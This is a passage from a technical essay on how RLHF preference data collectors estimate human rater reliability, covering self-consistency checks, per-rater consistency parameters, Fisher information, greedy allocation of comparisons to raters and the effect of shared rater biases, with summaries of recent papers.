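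The last row of the table supports the opposing view. A rater who misses a false statement in a response has made an ordinary error. The other rows are weaker evidence than they look, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. Almost any two responses differ in length, so a careless click can look like a preference for brevity.

### Asking the same person twice

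Repeating a question helps separate the two explanations. If the experts in the example above each make random errors 17% of the time, they will contradict themselves on 28% of repeated comparisons, whereas if they have stable tastes, they never will.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recommends this kind of self-consistency check over comparing raters with an expert. If careful people split 60 to 40 on a comparison, a careful rater agrees with an equally careful expert only 52% of the time, while a rater who guesses agrees 50% of the time. Telling them apart this way would take thousands of questions. But a guesser who answers five questions twice has only a 1 in 32 chance of giving the same answers both times.

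Real raters sometimes contradict themselves. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had scored two nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%, though the prompts were less alike. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

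Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that some answers don't reflect any preference, and that people construct others on the spot from whatever they notice. They reject inattention as a full explanation because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. The evidence is less direct for comparisons than for scores, since someone who gives lower scores on a bad day may still rank two responses in the same order.

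They also found that removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because consistent raters judged content more harmful on average. That difference may partly be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, selecting raters by consistency would also select for a stricter view of harm.

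A rater's judgement may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that stress or distressing material could shift what raters prefer. They propose a test but have not yet measured the effect. Suppose rested raters choose response A 70% of the time and strained ones 40%, and half the answers come from each state. The data will show 55%, however many answers the collector gathers. If a whole team is under the same strain, its members may still agree, so checking agreement may not reveal the problem.

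### Reliable by whose standard

A collector can define reliability by choosing a standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project used raters to extend the designers' judgement. The designers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under this standard, a rater's error probability is the chance of disagreeing with the designers, and the allocation methods apply as before.

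Other standards rank the same raters differently. Liu, Shi and Sun ask in their 2026 survey of RLHF whether the target should be an average preference, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or some compromise. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones. A rater who always prefers detail is very reliable for the second group but very unreliable for the first.

If the collector wants to know how users' preferences split, the raters have to be a representative sample. Assigning raters by their agreement with the majority would turn a 60–40 split into nearly 100–0. The collector should instead assign raters at random, or sample each group in proportion to its size, and use reliability only to remove people who aren't expressing a preference.

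### Consistency in place of an error probability

The usual preference model keeps a shared reward but drops the fixed error probability. It is the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate consistency parameter β_w for each rater w. If two responses differ in reward by Δ, rater w prefers the better one with probability σ(β_w Δ).

Under this model, a rater's error rate depends on the comparison. A rater with β = 1 errs 12% of the time when Δ = 2 and 38% when Δ = 0.5. For a rater with β = 3, the rates are 0.2% and 18%. If the more consistent rater (β = 3) gets the close comparisons and the other gets the clear ones, their observed error rates will be 18% and 12%, and ranking them by error rate will put them in the wrong order. Estimating β and the rewards together can correct for this.

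Raters' choices depend only on the product βΔ, so doubling every β and halving every reward difference leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and the collector must choose a scale. The model also can't represent people who want different things. A careful rater who prefers short answers will get a low β if the shared reward often favours long ones, and may be hard to distinguish from someone who guesses.

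### How much one answer reveals about the gap

The most consistent rater isn't always the most informative. Write q for σ(βΔ), the chance that the rater picks the better response. The logarithm of the probability of the observed answer is log q if the rater picks the better response and log(1 − q) otherwise. Its derivative with respect to Δ is β(1 − q) in the first case and −βq in the second. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely answers pin down Δ, is the average square of this derivative:

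q × β²(1 − q)² + (1 − q) × β²q² = β²q(1 − q).

In full, this is β²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)).

| Reward difference Δ | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.235 | 1.342 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.407 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

At Δ = 2, the rater with β = 1 provides almost five times as much information per answer as the rater with β = 3. The standard error of Δ after n independent answers is about 1/√(n × information), so 100 answers give 0.31 with the first rater and 0.67 with the second. As in Freedman and colleagues' model, occasional mistakes help show how large the gap is. For any gap, the most informative β is about 2.4/Δ, at which a rater is right about 92% of the time.

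This reverses the usual ranking of raters only when the goal is to measure how much better one response is. The rater with β = 3 is still the better choice for finding out which response is better. The reversal also doesn't apply to raters with a fixed error probability, because their mistakes carry no information about the size of the gap.

### Choosing comparisons and raters together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this formula to choose comparisons and raters together. They describe each response by a list of numbers taken from a language model, and make the reward a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ. If z is the difference between the two responses' lists, then Δ = θᵀz, and one answer adds the matrix

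c × zzᵀ, where c = β²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)).

Let H be the sum of these matrices so far. A larger determinant of H means a smaller region of plausible weights θ. Adding an answer multiplies the determinant by 1 + c × zᵀH⁻¹z, and the algorithm picks the comparison and rater that make this factor largest. The term zᵀH⁻¹z is large when earlier answers provide little information about this comparison. For a given comparison, the best rater is the one with the highest c, who does not necessarily have the highest β.

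The log determinant of H is monotone and submodular if every c is fixed and H starts as a positive multiple of the identity matrix. An answer adds log(1 + c × zᵀH⁻¹z), and zᵀH⁻¹z cannot increase as H grows. After subtracting the starting value, the objective meets the conditions of the greedy theorem, so greedy would guarantee at least half the best value under rater capacities and a budget. Unlike a sum of label information over comparisons, this objective also increases less when a new comparison resembles earlier ones.

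Wrong values of β change each c but leave the objective submodular. If every estimated c is between a and b times the true one, the estimated objective is also between a and b times the true objective, because log(1 + ax) ≥ a log(1 + x) when a is at most 1 and log(1 + bx) ≤ b log(1 + x) when b is at least 1. The a/(2b) bound therefore applies. Mistaking a rater with β = 3 for one with β = 1 on comparisons with Δ = 2 makes c 4.7 times too large, which lowers the guarantee to about 11%.

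The guarantee doesn't cover Liu and colleagues' whole procedure. They re-estimate θ after every answer, which changes Δ and every c, so the objective changes too. They also describe a faster version that takes the best 50 or 100 pairs at once without updating H between them, so it may pick redundant pairs. They set no capacities, so one rater could get every comparison.

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) also maximise a log-determinant, but they choose only the questions and treat all raters alike. They let each question take any fraction of the budget, which makes the problem convex and easy to solve exactly. A collector could add raters and their capacities to this convex problem for any fixed set of c values. Solving it would give an upper limit on the value of the best allocation, and so show how close greedy had come to the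 best.

Liu and colleagues' main simulation had 20 raters, with β between 0 and 2, and 1,000 answers. The error in θ was 3.30 with random choices, 2.16 when the algorithm chose only raters, 1.48 when it chose only comparisons, and 1.25 when it chose both. They also added random amounts of up to 3 to the β values used for selection and report that performance remained stable. This is consistent with rough estimates being good enough for allocation, but every error was upward and none was designed to reverse the order of the raters.

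They then used PRISM, with 14 groups of people in place of individual raters, and estimated a β for each group on each of 22 topics. With a budget of 5,000 answers and batches of 50, the method produced a reward model whose picks from sets of two to four responses had an average human score of 69.7 out of 100. The average was 69.3 when the algorithm chose only raters, 68.4 when it chose only comparisons, and 68.7 with random choices. Liu and colleagues fixed the scale by setting β to 1 for every group on the first topic, which assumes that all groups are equally consistent there. PRISM also has only one person's judgement of each item, as Jha points out, so the data can't show what a different group would have answered.

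### When most raters share a bias

Estimating reliability from agreement can put raters in the wrong order. Suppose five raters judge every comparison. Three always choose the longer response, which is wrong 30% of the time. The other two judge independently and are each right 85% of the time. The three outvote the two, so the majority label is always the longer response. An independent rater agrees with it when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

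0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 64% of the time.

| | Agreement with majority | True accuracy | Estimated information (bits) | True information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each biased rater | 100% | 70% | 1 | 0.12 |
| Each independent rater | 64% | 85% | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Greedy allocation therefore assigns comparisons to the biased raters first. With one rating per comparison, 30% of the labels are wrong, compared with 15% if the independent raters had done the work. Collecting all three biased ratings leaves the error at 30%, but a majority vote of one biased rater and two independent ones would reduce it to 9.9%. Joint inference doesn't solve the problem, because with many comparisons, power iteration gives each biased rater about twice the weight of an independent one, and the longer response still always wins.

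Test questions rank the raters correctly if the longer response is wrong as often in the test as in the real work. If the collector uses only very clear questions, and the longer response is right in 95% of them, the biased raters again score higher. A few questions in which the longer response is clearly worse would expose them. With five such questions, a biased rater gets all of them wrong, while a rater who is right 85% of the time has a 97% chance of getting at least three right. This works only for biases the collector has thought of.

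Using a language model as the reference can introduce its own bias. Jha tested three models as judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A collector who scored raters against these judges would tend to rank the crowd workers too high.

Shared errors also break the proof that information is submodular. The proof assumes that once the correct label is known, earlier answers don't change the uncertainty about a rater's answer. When raters share errors, earlier answers help predict the rater's mistakes, so this uncertainty falls as ratings accumulate. If it falls more than the uncertainty about the answer when the label is unknown, the gain from adding the rater's answer rises, as it did for Dev and Eve.

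For the three biased raters, both uncertainties drop to zero after the first answer, so the second and third ratings add no information. A collector who knew that each rater was wrong 30% of the time, but assumed independent errors, would estimate that the three ratings together provide 0.31 bits, when they actually provide 0.12.

### What current methods do with the estimates

Most recent work on raters in preference data uses estimates of their reliability after the data has been collected. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* models each rater with a table of the probabilities that they answer A, B or tie, given whether the true preference is A, B or tie. It uses EM to estimate these tables and the true preferences together. It then drops comparisons it infers to be ties, and gives the rest more weight in training when reliable raters agree.

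The experiments used HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which has 227 raters. On MultiPref, the average estimated reliability was 0.65, and many of the raters with the lowest scores had judged very few comparisons. The share of comparisons labeled as ties rose from 12% to 29%. The trained models were then compared with GPT-4 on a standard test that corrects for length. The win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained directly on the comparisons rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most other combinations of model and training method also improved, one by 7 points, though a few did slightly worse on at least one test.

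It is less clear that knowing the individual raters produced the gain. HelpSteer2 has no rater identities, so the experiment treated each position in the list of ratings (first, second and so on) as if it were a person. The same Llama model's win rate still rose by 3.0 points, slightly more than on MultiPref. The paper's interpretation is that the positions capture real differences between raters. But much of the benefit may come from dropping or down-weighting disputed comparisons, which doesn't require knowing who gave each rating.

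*Users as Annotators* estimates the attentiveness of ordinary chatbot users without repeating any question. It shows each user responses from a stronger model and a weaker one. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time and a careless one 50%. After 50 comparisons, that difference is more than three standard deviations. If the two models are equally good, μ is 0.5 and attentive users can't be distinguished from careless ones by their choices.

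The experiments simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to supply the attentive answers. Training only on answers from the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised the win rate over the original model from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 58% to 64% in another. In a third setting the gain was only one point. The main version of the method assumes μ is known and the same for everyone. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style would therefore look careless, and the filter would remove a real preference.

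| Method | Source of the answers | What the estimates change |
|---|---|---|
| *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* | Real raters | Labels and training weights |
| *Users as Annotators* | Simulated users | Whose answers to keep |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated raters; groups of real people | Who judges what, and how to weigh the answers |

Only the last of these affects allocation. The other two could too if the collector used their estimates to assign the next batch, but neither was tested that way.

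### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published test of greedy allocation under rater capacities on real preference data. Existing datasets make such a test difficult because comparing two allocations requires knowing what each rater would have said about comparisons that went to someone else. MultiPref keeps individual answers, but only four of its 227 raters judged each comparison, so it contains less than 2% of the possible rater-comparison pairs. PRISM has one rater per item and HelpSteer2 has no rater identities, so both are even less suitable.

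The closest experiment is in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), which spends a limited budget on several sources of annotation to estimate, from data collected under one decision rule, how well another would work. Its realistic test is built from 6.1 million records of students answering problems. Greedy choices usually came close to the best allocation, but starting from the greedy solution and adjusting all the annotations together came closer. Joint adjustment also did better than greedy choices in a test designed to include annotations that do harm at first or when bought alone. Preference data with shared biases could create similar problems, because the value of one rating then depends on which others the collector buys.
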